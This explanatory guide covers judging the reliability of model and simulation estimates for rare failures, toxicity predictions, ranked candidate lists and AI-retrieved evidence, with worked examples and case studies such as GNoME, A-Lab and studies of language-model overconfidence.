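Estimating the probability of a rare failure by simulation takes many runs. If the true probability is 0.0001, a million runs will produce about 100 failures, and at an hour per run that is 114 years of computing. Engineers therefore run the simulator a few thousand times, train a model called a surrogate or emulator on the inputs and outputs, and use it for the million runs. Materials scientists do the same with quantum-mechanical calculations, which are too slow for large systems.

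The error of a substitute has two parts:

substitute − world = (substitute − simulator) + (simulator − world)

Engineers can measure the difference between the substitute and the simulator by testing the substitute on simulator runs left out of its training. Only experiments can reveal the difference between the simulator and the world. If the substitute matches the simulator to within about 2 degrees, but the simulator ignores heat radiating from nearby equipment and comes out 60 degrees too low, the substitute will be too low by the same amount, give or take about 2 degrees. The best prediction should then have been 510 °C, and the chance of exceeding 600 °C is 0.036, about 27 times the reported figure. Training the substitute on more runs would bring it closer to the simulator but would not correct the simulator's error.

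Even as a copy of the simulator, a substitute may be least accurate near failure, where its errors most affect the risk estimate. At a failure probability of 0.0013, a training set of 2,000 runs contains about three failures, so the 2-degree figure comes almost entirely from runs in which the vessel was safe. A sensible remedy is to run the original simulator on the inputs for which the substitute predicts 580 to 620 °C. Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), a report for the UK's nuclear regulator, says more generally that test data should represent the items of concern, even if the test data then has a different mix from the training data.

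*OECD NEA project gets ahead of AI use in nuclear industry* (Nuclear News, 2026) reports that an international group of nuclear regulators, operators and developers suggested using AI tools only under the conditions they were trained on and checking their output against physics models. The second safeguard is weaker if the AI learned from the same physics model, because the two would then agree whether or not they were right. An experiment is a better check, or a simulator with different assumptions if no experiment is possible.

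### Computing an applicability domain

To check whether a chemical lies inside a model's applicability domain, software first represents the chemical as a list of numbers. These may be descriptors, such as molecular weight, or a fingerprint, which records the presence or absence of many small structural features. The software then calculates how far the chemical is from those in the training set.

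The simplest method measures how far a new chemical is from the centre of the training set. Leverage refines this by accounting for how widely the training chemicals spread in each direction. Its formula is *h* = *x*ᵀ(*X*ᵀ*X*)⁻¹*x*, where *x* is the new chemical's list of descriptors and *X* is the table of descriptors for the training set. *Explainable Multi-Isoform QSAR, PubChem Concordance, and Applicability-Domain-Guided Prioritization*, a search for drug candidates, sets the warning threshold at 3(*p* + 1)/*n*, for *p* descriptors and *n* training chemicals.

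Nearest-neighbour methods measure a new chemical's distance from the most similar training chemicals, not from the centre of the training data. Hosni, Gillet and Marchese Robinson (2026), in *Explicit Applicability Domain Calculations*, average the distance from a new chemical to its three nearest training chemicals and compare the result with the same average for the training chemicals themselves. The distance between two chemicals is one minus the share of structural features they have in common. Suppose the training chemicals' averages have a mean of 0.40 and a standard deviation of 0.10, and a new chemical's three nearest neighbours lie at 0.55, 0.60 and 0.65, which gives an average of 0.60. If the training averages follow a normal distribution, only 2.3% of the training chemicals would be at least that isolated. This is below the 5% cut-off, so the new chemical is outside the applicability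 domain.

These methods can contradict each other. For example, a model might be trained on ten chemicals, five with molecular weights from 140 to 160 and five from 440 to 460. A new chemical that weighs 300 is exactly at the centre, so with weight as the only descriptor its leverage is 0.1, the lowest value possible and well below the warning line of 0.6. By that measure it is safely inside the model's domain. Yet its nearest neighbour is 140 units away, while the training chemicals have neighbours 5 units away, so the nearest-neighbour method puts it far outside. The nearest-neighbour method is more useful here, because the training data include nothing like the new chemical.

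How a molecule is described also matters. *Physics-Based Molecular Fingerprints from Spectral Graph Theory Provide Efficient Geometry-Aware Measures* (2026) compared several fingerprints by how well distance to the nearest training molecule identified a model's worst predictions. A new fingerprint that reflects molecular geometry did best in five of seven tasks, though the benefit was modest. More descriptors do not necessarily help. *Fast and Interpretable Machine Learning Modelling of Atmospheric Molecular Clusters* (2025) explains that with very many descriptors, most training cases can be almost equally far away, so finding the nearest one reveals little.

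Someone also has to decide which chemicals count as inside the range a model covers. *Scikit-fingerprints* (2026), a free software library, offers eleven methods for this. *GenoITS*, a tool for predicting damage to genes, runs four and counts a chemical as inside if it passes any one of them. Suppose each of four methods rejects 20% of chemicals, independently of the others. Requiring a chemical to pass any one method would reject 0.2% of chemicals, while requiring it to pass all four would reject 59%. Real methods overlap, so the gap would be smaller, but calling a chemical "inside" means little without stating the rule.

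A cut-off based on measured error is more defensible. In a search for materials with an unusual work function (the energy needed to remove an electron from a surface), *Accelerated Discovery of Materials with Extreme Work Functions through Uncertainty-Aware Multi-Fidelity Screening* (2026) set the cut-off at the distance where the model's typical error reached about half the natural spread of the data.

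When methods disagree, the toxicologist should look at the most similar chemicals rather than go with the majority result. The three nearest give her real evidence if they have Ames results and share the part of the impurity that might react with DNA, but very little if they resemble it only in size and solubility. Under the OECD framework, a prediction for a chemical clearly outside the model's domain should not be taken further without a valid justification. Such predictions are often right, as most of the low-scoring ones in the collection of Amberg and colleagues were, but the rule concerns what a prediction can support. The domain cannot always be checked, since *A Review of Quantitative Structure–Activity Relationship (QSAR) Models* found that about 37% of models for thyroid disruption did not define one.

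### What an ensemble's spread can reveal

Unlike an applicability domain, which gives only a warning, an ensemble gives a margin of error. A developer trains several models, each on a different random part of the data or from a different random starting point, and runs them all on the new case. The average of their outputs is the prediction, and the spread indicates the uncertainty.

Five models can give two impurities the same average risk estimate of 12% with very different spreads. For one impurity, the estimates might be 8, 10, 11, 13 and 18%, and for the other, 1, 2, 4, 13 and 40%. The second average is a poor estimate because the result depends heavily on which part of the data a model was trained on. This is epistemic uncertainty, which testing the impurity or a closely related compound would reduce.

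A narrow spread is weaker evidence of a reliable prediction than a wide spread is of an unreliable one. All five models learned from the same records, so if laboratories labeled a weak mutagen harmless, the models may agree on the wrong answer. *Uncertainty in the era of machine learning for atomistic modeling* (2025) describes work in which an ensemble's spread agreed closely with a measure of how thinly the training data covered the case. This supports using both measures to detect unfamiliar cases, but neither can detect an error present throughout the data.

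### Conformal prediction, step by step

Conformal prediction builds a range from the errors that a model has already made. It works with any model:

1. Set aside 99 cases with known outcomes that the model has not trained on.
2. Predict each one and write down the size of the error.
3. Sort the 99 errors from smallest to largest.
4. For a 90% target, take the 90th smallest error as the cut-off.
5. Predict the new case, then add and subtract the cut-off.

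If the 90th smallest error is 40 °C and the model predicts 450 °C for a new vessel, the range is 410 to 490 °C.

The cut-off is the 90th smallest of the 99 calibration errors because the new case adds a 100th error. If the new case resembles the others, its error is equally likely to rank anywhere from 1st to 100th, so it has a 90% chance of being no larger than the cut-off. In general, with *n* calibration cases and a target *t*, the cut-off is the error at place (*n* + 1)*t*, rounded up, counting from the smallest.

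The argument doesn't assume a bell curve or an accurate model, since a poor model gets wide ranges. But 90% is an average over all cases. If the ranges contain the true temperature for 97.5% of 800 ordinary vessels and 60% of 200 odd ones, they are right for 780 ordinary vessels and 120 odd ones, or 900 out of 1,000. An engineer with an odd vessel still has a range that is wrong 40% of the time. The 90% is also an average over possible calibration sets. With any particular set of 99 cases, the true rate will typically be between 87% and 93%.

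The method is of little help with rare failures. A 99% range needs at least 99 calibration cases (cases with known outcomes), and with exactly 99, its cut-off is the largest error among them. A range that fails only once in 10,000 cases would need at least 9,999.

New cases must also resemble the calibration cases, and new chemicals often don't. Hosni and colleagues tested this with ranges that should have contained the measured value 68% of the time, using a refined method that gives wider ranges to cases that are harder to predict. For chemicals acting on an enzyme called COX-2, the ranges contained the measured value 69% of the time in one random test set, but 61% of the time in a test set of unfamiliar chemical families.

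The researchers then tested whether an applicability domain could identify the unreliable ranges. Across 21 collections of such data, coverage was usually lower outside the domain than inside it, though coverage inside was also slightly below 68%. In the agrochemical company Syngenta's measurements of how chemicals divide between oil and water, coverage exceeded 68% in two of four periods for chemicals inside the domain and in none for those outside. Most of the differences were small enough to be due to chance, but they were mainly in the same direction. It makes sense to trust a conformal range only after checking that the case lies inside the domain.

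The share of chemicals outside the domain ranged from 2 to 4% in new test sets for one group of data to between 57 and 96% in another. The first group had very diverse training chemicals. When training chemicals are far apart, a new chemical has to be very far from them to count as outside the domain, so being inside it is a weaker assurance for that group.

### Calibration on cases like this one

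A developer's test results may not apply to the case at hand. Hagag, Elsayed and Abdelbaky (2026), in *A review on advances in chemical compound toxicology prediction*, warn that randomly splitting data into training and test sets makes a model look more accurate than it is, because near-identical chemicals end up in both sets. Testing on chemicals from new families, from a later period or from another laboratory is more informative.

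The expert can run a small check herself. Suppose she finds 50 tested chemicals from the same family as her impurity, and the model gave each about a 10% chance of being mutagenic. If the model is right, about five should be mutagens. If twelve are, the model is probably wrong about this family, since chance alone would produce twelve or more only about three times in a thousand. She should then start from the observed 24% rather than 10%, even if the model's overall record is good. If seven are mutagens, she has learned little, because chance often produces that many.

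Very small failure probabilities cannot be checked directly by testing. To show with 95% confidence that a failure rate is below 0.0001 per trial, engineers would need about 30,000 trials without a failure. There are not 30,000 reactors to test, so an estimate that low for a reactor always depends on simulation and judgement. The assessor can check parts of the estimate, such as how often valves stick or how fast cracks grow, but not the final number.

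### What the stated range leaves out

A range covers only the sources of error that somebody chose to vary. For the steel vessel, "450 °C, give or take 50" covers the two measured inputs. Suppose that experiments on similar vessels show the simulator erring by about 30 degrees in either direction:

| Source of error | Typical size | In the stated range? |
|---|---|---|
| Fuel heat and steel conductivity | 50 °C | Yes |
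| Substitute compared with simulator | 2 °C | No |
| Simulator compared with experiments | 30 °C | No |
| A vent left shut after maintenance | Unknown | No |

Adding the two missing figures raises the typical error from 50 to 58 degrees and nearly quadruples the chance of passing 600 °C, from 0.0013 to 0.005. Almost all of the increase comes from the simulator, although developers find it much easier to report the accuracy of the substitute. The shut vent can't be included in the sum, so the engineer has to state in writing that the estimate holds only if the vent is open.

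### Three simulators and one limit

Credible simulators sometimes disagree. Suppose an engineer must decide whether a tank of radioactive waste would survive an earthquake. The limit on the probability of failure is 0.0001. Three simulators with respectable records give 0.00001, 0.00004 and 0.0002.

The mean of the three simulators' estimates is about 0.00008, so the tank passes on the mean, but one simulator puts it at twice the limit. If exactly one simulator is right and each is equally likely to be, the mean is a fair summary for a single tank, but it doesn't show the one in three chance that the design is unacceptable. Building ten such tanks on the same soil wouldn't spread that risk, because either all of them would be acceptable or none would.

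The pass also depends on equal weights, which nobody has justified. The mean crosses the limit if the most pessimistic simulator gets more than 43% of the weight instead of 33%. A specialist who finds that simulator slightly more convincing than the others would have to fail the tank.

The engineer should therefore find out why the simulators differ. She discovers that their makers assumed different soil. Stiff soil carries earthquake waves faster and, at this site, shakes the tank less. She runs all three again with the same wave speed:

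| Wave speed in the soil | Simulator A | Simulator B | Simulator C |
|---|---|---|---|
| As each maker assumed | 0.00001 (400 m/s) | 0.00004 (350 m/s) | 0.0002 (250 m/s) |
| 400 m/s in all three | 0.00001 | 0.00003 | 0.00005 |
| 250 m/s in all three | 0.00012 | 0.00016 | 0.0002 |

The tank passes in all three simulators on stiff soil and fails in all three on soft soil, so the simulators disagree because they assume different ground conditions. A borehole test can measure the wave speed in the soil. Before anyone drills, she runs intermediate values and finds that the tank passes in all three simulators above 325 m/s and fails in all three below 260 m/s. A measurement of 360 ± 15 m/s would therefore settle the disagreement. A measurement of 300 m/s would not, and she would have to strengthen the tank or treat it as failing. More runs of any simulator with its original soil assumption would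 not help either.

Until the test is done, her report should give the three results separately and say that one exceeds the limit, mainly because of the soil. It should also say that the estimate does not yet support approval, and state what measured speed would change that. It can include the mean, with its weights. The second edition of OECD's *(Q)SAR Assessment Framework* introduced a form for toxicologists who combine several QSAR predictions.

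### The confidence that language models state

A language model that drafts an assessment can attach a percentage or a phrase such as "very unlikely" to a claim. The model generates these estimates as text, like the rest of the draft, so there is no evidence that they are calibrated unless someone has tested them against outcomes. In tests, the stated confidence is usually too high.

In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) tested eleven models on several sets of questions. The models stated 88% confidence on average but were right 79% of the time. The gap depended on difficulty, with most models underconfident on easy science questions and badly overconfident on hard ones.

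In one test in the study, models had to guess a person's age at death from their sex and minimum age, and estimate the probability that the guess was close. Official life tables supply the true probability. For guesses within one year, the models' estimates averaged 34.2%, while the true figure was 9.6%. Over the whole test, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was about 4 percentage points for models that reason before answering, compared with 15 for the others.

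Newer models have replaced all eleven, but later tests on hard material still find overconfidence. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026), a model stated how likely it was to settle each of 87 open conjectures in geometry and then tried. It expected to succeed on 62% and succeeded on 10%:

| Stated probability | Conjectures | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 2 |
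| 60–69% | 19 | 1 |
| 70–79% | 17 | 3 |
| 80–89% | 8 | 3 |
| 90% or more | 1 | 0 |

The model's probabilities are informative only in their order, and their absolute values are useless. In random pairs of a solved and an unsolved conjecture, the model had given the solved one the higher probability about 71% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A user with such a record could read "80-something per cent" as "about one in three", although eight cases are too few to rely on. Solving open conjectures is also much harder than summarising a toxicity file.

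This repair fails if the estimates are also in the wrong order. *Confidence-Based Adaptive Retrieval Fails Where It Matters Most* (2026) tested whether a model's confidence could be used to decide when it should look up documents before answering medical questions. On specialist questions, the model's confidence was almost unrelated to whether its answers were right, and none of five correction methods fixed this. Such methods can raise or lower confidence scores, but they cannot separate wrong answers from right ones with the same scores. The paper recommends looking up documents by default in fields where nobody has checked the model's confidence.

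Errors also tend to come with high confidence. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) tested models from six laboratories on questions where the evidence was buried. Of 167 wrong answers, 120 had a stated confidence above 80 out of 100, and only 15 had one below 50. OpenAI's model stated about 98 but was right about 82% of the time, while Anthropic's was only mildly overconfident. In *VIALS* (2026), a test on images from the life sciences, high-confidence answers were 6 to 20 percentage points more accurate than the rest but still right at most 30% of the time. A reviewer who checks only the claims a model marks as doubtful would therefore miss most of its errors.

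Results in chemistry are no more encouraging. Mirza, Alampara and colleagues (2025) found in *A framework for evaluating the chemical knowledge and reasoning abilities* that the best models of the time outscored the best of 19 chemists overall, but did less well on toxicity and safety and made overconfident predictions. Today's models know more, but the most accurate one answers 68% of questions correctly on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*, a test of factual recall across several professional fields.

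*Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) cites experiments in which people adjusted how much they relied on an AI according to how confident it sounded. They did better when the doubt it expressed was reliable. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026), a summary of controlled studies, adds that citations can raise trust even when the cited material gives weak support. A confident tone and citations can therefore persuade a toxicologist even when the evidence is the same.

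An assessor can protect herself by asking the AI to state its confidence in numbers instead of phrases, and by recording each number with the eventual answer. Until that record exists, she may use the stated confidence to choose what to check first, but she should never include it in the risk estimate. If the AI says it is 95% confident that an impurity is harmless, that does not mean the impurity has a 5% chance of being a mutagen.

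### Signs that an estimate cannot carry the decision

How good an estimate has to be depends on its use. A rough 12% may be enough to decide which of forty impurities to test first, and not nearly enough to clear one for daily use. The signs below count against an alarming estimate as much as against a reassuring one, and each is a reason to order a test, add a margin or escalate:

- The limit lies within the range of credible results, or a modest change in one assumption carries the estimate across it.
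- Every accuracy figure compares the model with a simulator, and none compares it with a measurement.
- Nobody has defined an applicability domain, or the case lies outside it in a way that matters for the harm in question, as when engineers judged the foam that struck the space shuttle Columbia with a model built on far smaller pieces.
- The probability is much smaller than the test record could reveal, such as 0.0001 from 300 cases.
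- Several models agree, but they share their training data or their physics.
- The range reflects uncertain inputs only, with no allowance for a wrong model.
- Nobody can name a measurement that would change the estimate.
- The only support for a number is the confidence of the language model that wrote it.

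## Choosing from a ranked list of candidates

Experts often have to choose among many estimates, and the choice adds an error that no single estimate contains. Suppose a materials chemist needs a corrosion-resistant coating. A model has scored 100 candidate compounds, and her laboratory can make and test only ten.

### Why the top candidate disappoints

The model's score for each candidate is the candidate's true value plus an error. Even if the errors average zero, the top-ranked candidate will probably be worse than its score, because a positive error makes a candidate more likely to come first. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that anyone who picks the option with the highest estimate should expect to be disappointed.

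If three coatings all have a true value of 0 and the errors in their scores have a standard deviation of 1, the highest score will average 0.85, entirely through luck. With 30 such coatings, it will average about 2. Smith and Winkler found in simulations that this overestimate shrinks as the candidates' true values move apart, and the finding still held after their 2007 correction replaced some wrong figures.

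Suppose the true values of the chemist's 100 candidates have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the errors also have a standard deviation of 1. The variances add up to 2, so the scores have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The highest of 100 draws from a bell curve is on average 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, so the best score averages about 3.5. True values and errors contribute equally to the spread of the scores, so on average each accounts for half of a high score. The top-scoring candidate's expected true value is therefore only about 1.8.

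With 10,000 candidates, the top-scoring coating would have a score of about 5.4 and an expected true value of about 2.7. A longer list raises the expected true value of the coating she picks, but it also raises the amount by which the score is likely to exceed that value.

### Correcting the scores

The correction pulls each score towards the average of the list. Let the true values have mean *m* and standard deviation *τ*, and let the errors have standard deviation *σ*. The best straight-line prediction of true value from score has a slope equal to their covariance divided by the variance of the scores. Since the errors are unrelated to the true values, the covariance is *τ*² and the variance is *τ*² + *σ*². So:

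corrected value = *m* + *B* × (score − *m*), where *B* = *τ*² / (*τ*² + *σ*²)

If both distributions are normal, this is the candidate's expected true value, with a remaining uncertainty of *σ*√*B*. In the example *B* is 0.5, so a score of 3.5 becomes 1.8, give or take 0.7. The chemist doesn't need to reduce the top candidate's estimate further for having ranked first, because once she has used its score, its rank adds no information about its true value.

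She can estimate *σ* from past candidates that the laboratory has measured. Subtracting *σ*² from the variance of the scores then gives *τ*². Using the whole list to correct each member is a form of hierarchical Bayesian analysis. Smith and Winkler proposed it as the remedy. In the blog post *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a statistician recalls that he and a co-author published a similar solution a year later.

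Some scores need no correction, because a model trained to minimise its squared error already tends to pull its predictions toward the average. The chemist can check this by plotting past laboratory results against scores. If the results rise by one point for each point of score, she can use the scores unchanged. If they rise by half a point, she should halve each score's distance from the average.

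The correction can change the order of the candidates, including which one comes first, only when their errors differ in size. For example, a score of 3.5 with a typical error of 1 becomes 1.75, while a score of 3.0 with a typical error of 0.5 becomes 2.4, so the second candidate is the better choice.

The correction depends on the assumed spread of true values, and *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) warns that it fails if that assumption is wrong. If 99 coatings are ordinary and one is a breakthrough, the formula shrinks the breakthrough's estimate as though its high score were mostly luck. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (2025) describes a method that shrinks each result by its own factor, so an exceptional one can be shrunk less. Finding out whether a single high score reflects quality or luck still requires a test, because no formula can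 determine that from the score alone.

### Whether first place beats second

In a list like the chemist's, the second-best score averages about 3.0. After correction, the leader's score is 1.8 and the runner-up's is 1.5. Each corrected score is uncertain by 0.7, so the difference is uncertain by 0.7 × √2, or 1.0. With a lead of about 0.25 and an uncertainty of 1.0, the leader has a 60% chance of being the better coating.

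To be 95% sure, she would need a lead of 3.3 points in the original scores, which is nearly the gap between the leader and an average candidate. When two candidates are this close, she can reasonably choose between them on price or ease of manufacture.

### How many to test

Testing a group recovers most of what the scores miss. The figures below are approximate and assume that the laboratory measures true values exactly:

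| Candidates tested, from the top | Expected true value of the best one found | Chance that the group includes the best of the 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.8 | 20% |
| 5 | 2.3 | 57% |
| 10 | 2.4 | 74% |
| 100 | 2.5 | 100% |

The first five tests add far more than the next five. The chemist can set the cut-off to include every candidate with at least a one in four chance of beating the leader. Here, that means all those within 1.35 points of the leader's score, usually about six. That leaves four tests for candidates the chemist would not have chosen by rank alone.

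### A procedure for the list

1. *Check the scores against known successes and failures.* The chemist has the model score 20 coatings that worked and 20 that failed, none of them from its training data. If a success outranks a failure only slightly more than half the time, she has little reason to follow the ranking.

2. *Look for near-duplicates.* Five unrelated candidates that each have a 30% chance of working give an 83% chance of at least one success. Five versions of the same compound that work or fail together give 30%. Duplicates are not always easy to define. Johnson, Bruno and colleagues, in *Duplicate dilemma*, note that a leading crystal database holds over 90 structure determinations of a single compound, known for crystallising in many forms. For choosing tests, it makes sense to group candidates that would probably fail for the same reason.

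3. *Apply the constraints that the model did not know.* A coating may be too expensive, illegal in one market or impossible to spray. The research institute Ai2 found that its AutoDiscovery system, working with medical researchers, could produce hypotheses that were statistically surprising but made little clinical sense until the researchers added their knowledge.

4. *Spread the tests over uncertain candidates as well as high-scoring ones.* Suppose a coating is useful only above 2.0. A candidate at 1.0 ± 0.5 has a 2% chance of reaching that, while one at 0.8 ± 1.2 has a 16% chance, despite its lower expected value. The second figure is less reliable if the candidate lies outside the model's applicability domain, where the stated error may itself be wrong.

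5. *Test some low-ranked candidates, drawn at random.* Otherwise nobody learns what the model misses, because the rejected candidates have no recorded outcomes. One or two per project show little, but they add up. If 2 of 60 work, and the model has ranked 900 candidates that low, it has probably missed about 30 good ones. The true number could be anywhere from 4 to about 100.

With ten tests, she might take six candidates from the top, two uncertain ones and two from the bottom. She loses very little this way, since going from five top candidates to ten would raise the expected result by only about 0.1.

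### GNoME's crystals

In the best-known ranking in materials science, Merchant, Batzner and colleagues (2023) used Google DeepMind's GNoME models to filter more than a billion candidate crystals, then simulated the promising ones. *Scaling deep learning for materials discovery* reports that these simulations found 2.2 million crystals that were stable compared with those in an earlier database. Of these, 381,000 were still stable when also compared with the other new crystals.

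The reported hit rate of over 80% is the share of the model's picks that were also stable in a quantum-mechanical simulation, so it measures agreement with a simulator. The laboratory evidence is 736 crystals that other researchers had made independently. These show that the list contains real materials but do not give a success rate, because nobody had tried to make most of the others.

Cheetham and Seshadri (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery*, drew ten entries at random from the database of stable structures and found a known counterpart for each. Ten is a small sample, but this result would be unlikely if fewer than about three-quarters of the entries had counterparts.

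They trace much of the problem to the simulations, which effectively run at absolute zero. When a crystal contains two very similar metals, the simulation arranges them in a regular pattern. At the temperatures at which chemists make these compounds, the metals usually mix at random and form a material that chemists already know. This error affects a whole class of crystals in the same direction, so shrinking the scores would not remove it, and finding it took chemists who knew which metals mix.

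Other problems needed less expertise to find. About 41,700 entries, or 11% of the database, contain highly radioactive elements such as actinium and plutonium, and a filter by element would have removed them in minutes. Cheetham and Seshadri doubt that compounds of the scarcest of these elements can count as potential materials.

### A-Lab's disputed syntheses

A-Lab, a robotic laboratory at Berkeley, tried to make predicted crystals. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) reported 41 successes from 58 targets (71%) in 17 days. Robots mixed and heated the ingredients, and software judged from X-ray patterns whether each synthesis had worked. Human intervention raised the total to 43.

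Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, examined all 43 products and concluded that none was new. They thought the software had misidentified most of them, and that two-thirds were probably known compounds with randomly mixed metals that had been mistaken for new ones. Cheetham and Seshadri found the same error in GNoME.

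A-Lab's team later published an *Author Correction* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues) explaining that "new" had meant new to the prediction platform, not necessarily to science. The paper's title now has "inorganic" in place of "novel". The team also re-examined the X-ray patterns by hand, confirmed 36 of 40 successes and called the other four inconclusive. They dropped one compound that had been in the training data by mistake, which leaves 36 confirmed successes out of 57 targets, or 63%.

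The critics were right about novelty, and their point is largely conceded in the correction. It is harder to settle whether the robots made the intended crystals, because an ordered crystal and its randomly mixed version can produce such similar X-ray patterns that even rereading them by hand does not always tell the two apart. Before testing, a chemist should therefore write down what will count as a success, which known substances could give the same result, and which measurement would distinguish them.

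### Prospective tests in drug discovery

Drug researchers have tested rankings on a larger scale. In docking, software calculates how well each molecule in a virtual library fits into a protein, and chemists then make and test some of the highest-ranked ones. *The impact of library size and scale of testing on virtual screening* (2025) describes a screen in which researchers docked 1.7 billion molecules against the enzyme β-lactamase and tested 1,521. After an earlier screen of 99 million molecules, 44 were tested. The larger screen had twice the hit rate and yielded fifty times as many inhibitors.

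According to *Virtual screening validated*, a chemist's commentary on the study, hit rates fell steadily as scores worsened. This trend is good evidence that the ranking contained real information, and the researchers could see it only because they tested molecules with a range of scores. The commentary suggests testing at least 100 molecules. If the true hit rate is 10%, a team that tests 44 could easily observe anything from 2% to 20%, while a team that tests 1,521 would usually observe between 8.5% and 11.5%. The doubling is therefore uncertain, because it comes from a comparison with only 44 tests.

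This study compared two docking screens with each other, but a much smaller experiment compared an AI system with an expert. Gary Peltz, a researcher at Stanford University, asked Google's AI system Co-Scientist for three drugs that might treat liver fibrosis, a build-up of scar tissue. He chose two more himself because they featured prominently in the literature. Google DeepMind (2026) reports that two of the AI's three picks blocked fibrosis in human liver cells, while neither of his had any benefit. The AI's third suggestion was a class of drugs in which one compound was too toxic to the cells for further study, according to PsyPost's *Google's AI co-scientist just solved a biological mystery*.

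The AI's best pick, the cancer drug vorinostat, was unusual. Peltz found over 180,000 papers on liver fibrosis, but only two had directly investigated vorinostat for it. The published study, *AI-Assisted Drug Re-Purposing for Human Liver Fibrosis*, reports that the drug reduced one fibrosis-related change in cultured cells by 91%, but this is still a long way from a treatment for patients.

Peltz's test of five drugs, three picked by the AI and two by him, shows almost nothing about whether the expert or the model chooses better. If exactly two of the five drugs work and the picks are random, both will be among the AI's three 30% of the time. Peltz also chose his two for their prominence, and he might have chosen differently if he were trying to beat the AI. Distinguishing a 30% hit rate from a 40% one takes about 350 tests of the expert's picks and 350 of the model's.

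### A disavowed study of scientists' judgement

One paper seemed to supply evidence on that scale. *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation* (Toner-Rodgers, 2024) described 1,018 scientists at a large American company who received an AI tool that suggested new materials. It claimed that the top scientists used their knowledge of the field to pick out the AI's good suggestions, while others wasted resources testing false positives.

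The paper can no longer be cited as proof that expert judgement improves an AI's ranking. After an internal review, MIT announced in *Assuring an accurate research record* (2025) that it had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data" or in the truth of the research. It asked for the paper to be withdrawn. Daron Acemoglu and David Autor, two MIT economists thanked in the paper, said that nobody should rely on its findings in academic or public discussion.

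The claim may still be true. *The data-only illusion in materials discovery* (Smit and Garcia, 2026) argues that predictions will become real materials only if researchers combine AI with deep chemical insight. The GNoME and A-Lab disputes fit that view, since chemists caught errors that the models and simulations had missed. But the chemists were reviewing finished results, so the disputes don't show whether experts choosing from a ranked list in advance would have found more good materials than researchers following the model's order.

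### Choosing experiments instead of compounds

Sometimes the candidates are experiments. A geologist who suspects that hot fluids from magma deposited a body of ore could date the minerals, trace the source of the metals or analyse fluid trapped in the crystals, and each test costs money. *MineralExp* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how well AI agents make this choice. The researchers turned published studies of ore deposits into 277 cases, removed the findings and asked agents to choose from 19 types of experiment. They compared each choice with the experiments the original geologists had used, which averaged 3.5 types per case.

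Across 28 combinations of model and agent software, the agents chose between 71% and 92% of the types that the geologists had used. However, they also chose many others:

| Model (both with the same agent software) | Types chosen per case | Also in the original study | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 4.3 | 2.5 | 1.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 9.4 | 3.0 | 0.5 |

GPT-6.1 Sol had the best overall balance, with an F1 score of 64%, which combines the share of correct choices with the share of needed types found. DeepSeek's model found half a type more per case but chose five extra types to do so. That might be worthwhile for a cheap analysis, but not for one that uses up a rare drill core.

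An extra experiment may still be useful, because the scoring treats the original study as the correct answer, and its geologists may have skipped a useful test for lack of money or equipment. The detailed plans are a clearer weakness. GPT-6.1 Sol's plans at least partly covered about 84% of the original experiments but fully covered only 24%. The agents tended to propose a suitable textbook technique without specifying the right generation of mineral or the observation that would decide between two explanations. For each experiment on such a list, a geologist should identify a result that would change her mind, and cross out the experiment if there is none.

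## Selecting and checking the evidence the AI retrieves

Before a geologist pays for new experiments or a toxicologist orders an Ames test, they need to know what others have already found. An AI system now often searches for this evidence. The toxicologist asks whether anyone has tested her impurity or a closely related compound, and receives two pages of text with 30 citations. Whether she can rely on this answer depends on how the system found and used its documents.

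### How retrieval works

*Domain adaptation of large language models for geotechnical applications* (Fan, Liu and Chen, 2025) describes the usual retrieval method for ground engineering, where the documents include design codes and technical standards. Software splits each document into passages and converts each passage into a list of numbers called an embedding. Passages with similar meanings get similar embeddings. The software also converts the user's question into an embedding, selects the passages whose embeddings are closest to it, and adds those passages to the question. A language model then answers from this longer prompt.

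The system searches only its own collection, so it may miss a key study that sits in a company archive or an uncovered journal. The collection may also hold several publications of the same study. In one of four medical reviews that Lau and Golder (2025) examined in *Comparison of Elicit AI and Traditional Literature Searching in Evidence Syntheses*, 41 publications described only 35 studies. An AI that counts publications would treat the six extra ones as independent confirmation. The toxicologist can detect repeats by comparing laboratories, dates and doses. Some items may be retracted articles or old editions of guidelines, so she should check that anything she relies on has not been retracted or replaced.

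Splitting a document into passages can separate a finding from its conditions. An article might report in one paragraph that a chemical caused no extra mutations at any dose, and in the next that it caused many once the laboratory added liver enzymes, which imitate how the body processes chemicals. A system that retrieves only the first paragraph will report a negative result for a mutagen. Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, had a model compare about 300 extracts from two AI research systems with the full documents. About 4% of one system's extracts and 6% of the other's had lost necessary context. An expert can catch this error by reading the surrounding text in the article.

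Ranking loses far more relevant studies. The system keeps a limited number of close matches, so a study that uses an old name for the chemical may fall just below the cutoff. In early 2025, Lau and Golder put the questions behind the four reviews to Elicit, an AI research assistant. It found 39.5% of the relevant studies on average, compared with 94.5% for the original database searches. Elicit's search missed 91 studies, although 76 of them were in the collection it searched. It found another 34 but wrongly screened them out.

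The 94.5% is somewhat overstated, because nobody could count the studies that both methods missed. Elicit also found 11 relevant studies that the database searches had missed, so it was a useful supplement to them, though it could not replace them.

Sung, Altahsh and Garrison (2026), in *AI-Assisted Systematic Review*, had GPT-5 rank 144,120 abstracts for 25 reviews by Cochrane, an international network that reviews medical evidence. It placed 79% of the main reports of relevant studies in the top 15%. But a reader would have had to go through 89% of the abstracts to find all of these reports, and stopping any earlier would have missed at least one.

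In the last step, the model writes its answer and may cite a source that does not support what it wrote. The expert can detect this only by comparing the cited sentence with the source.

### A procedure for selecting the evidence

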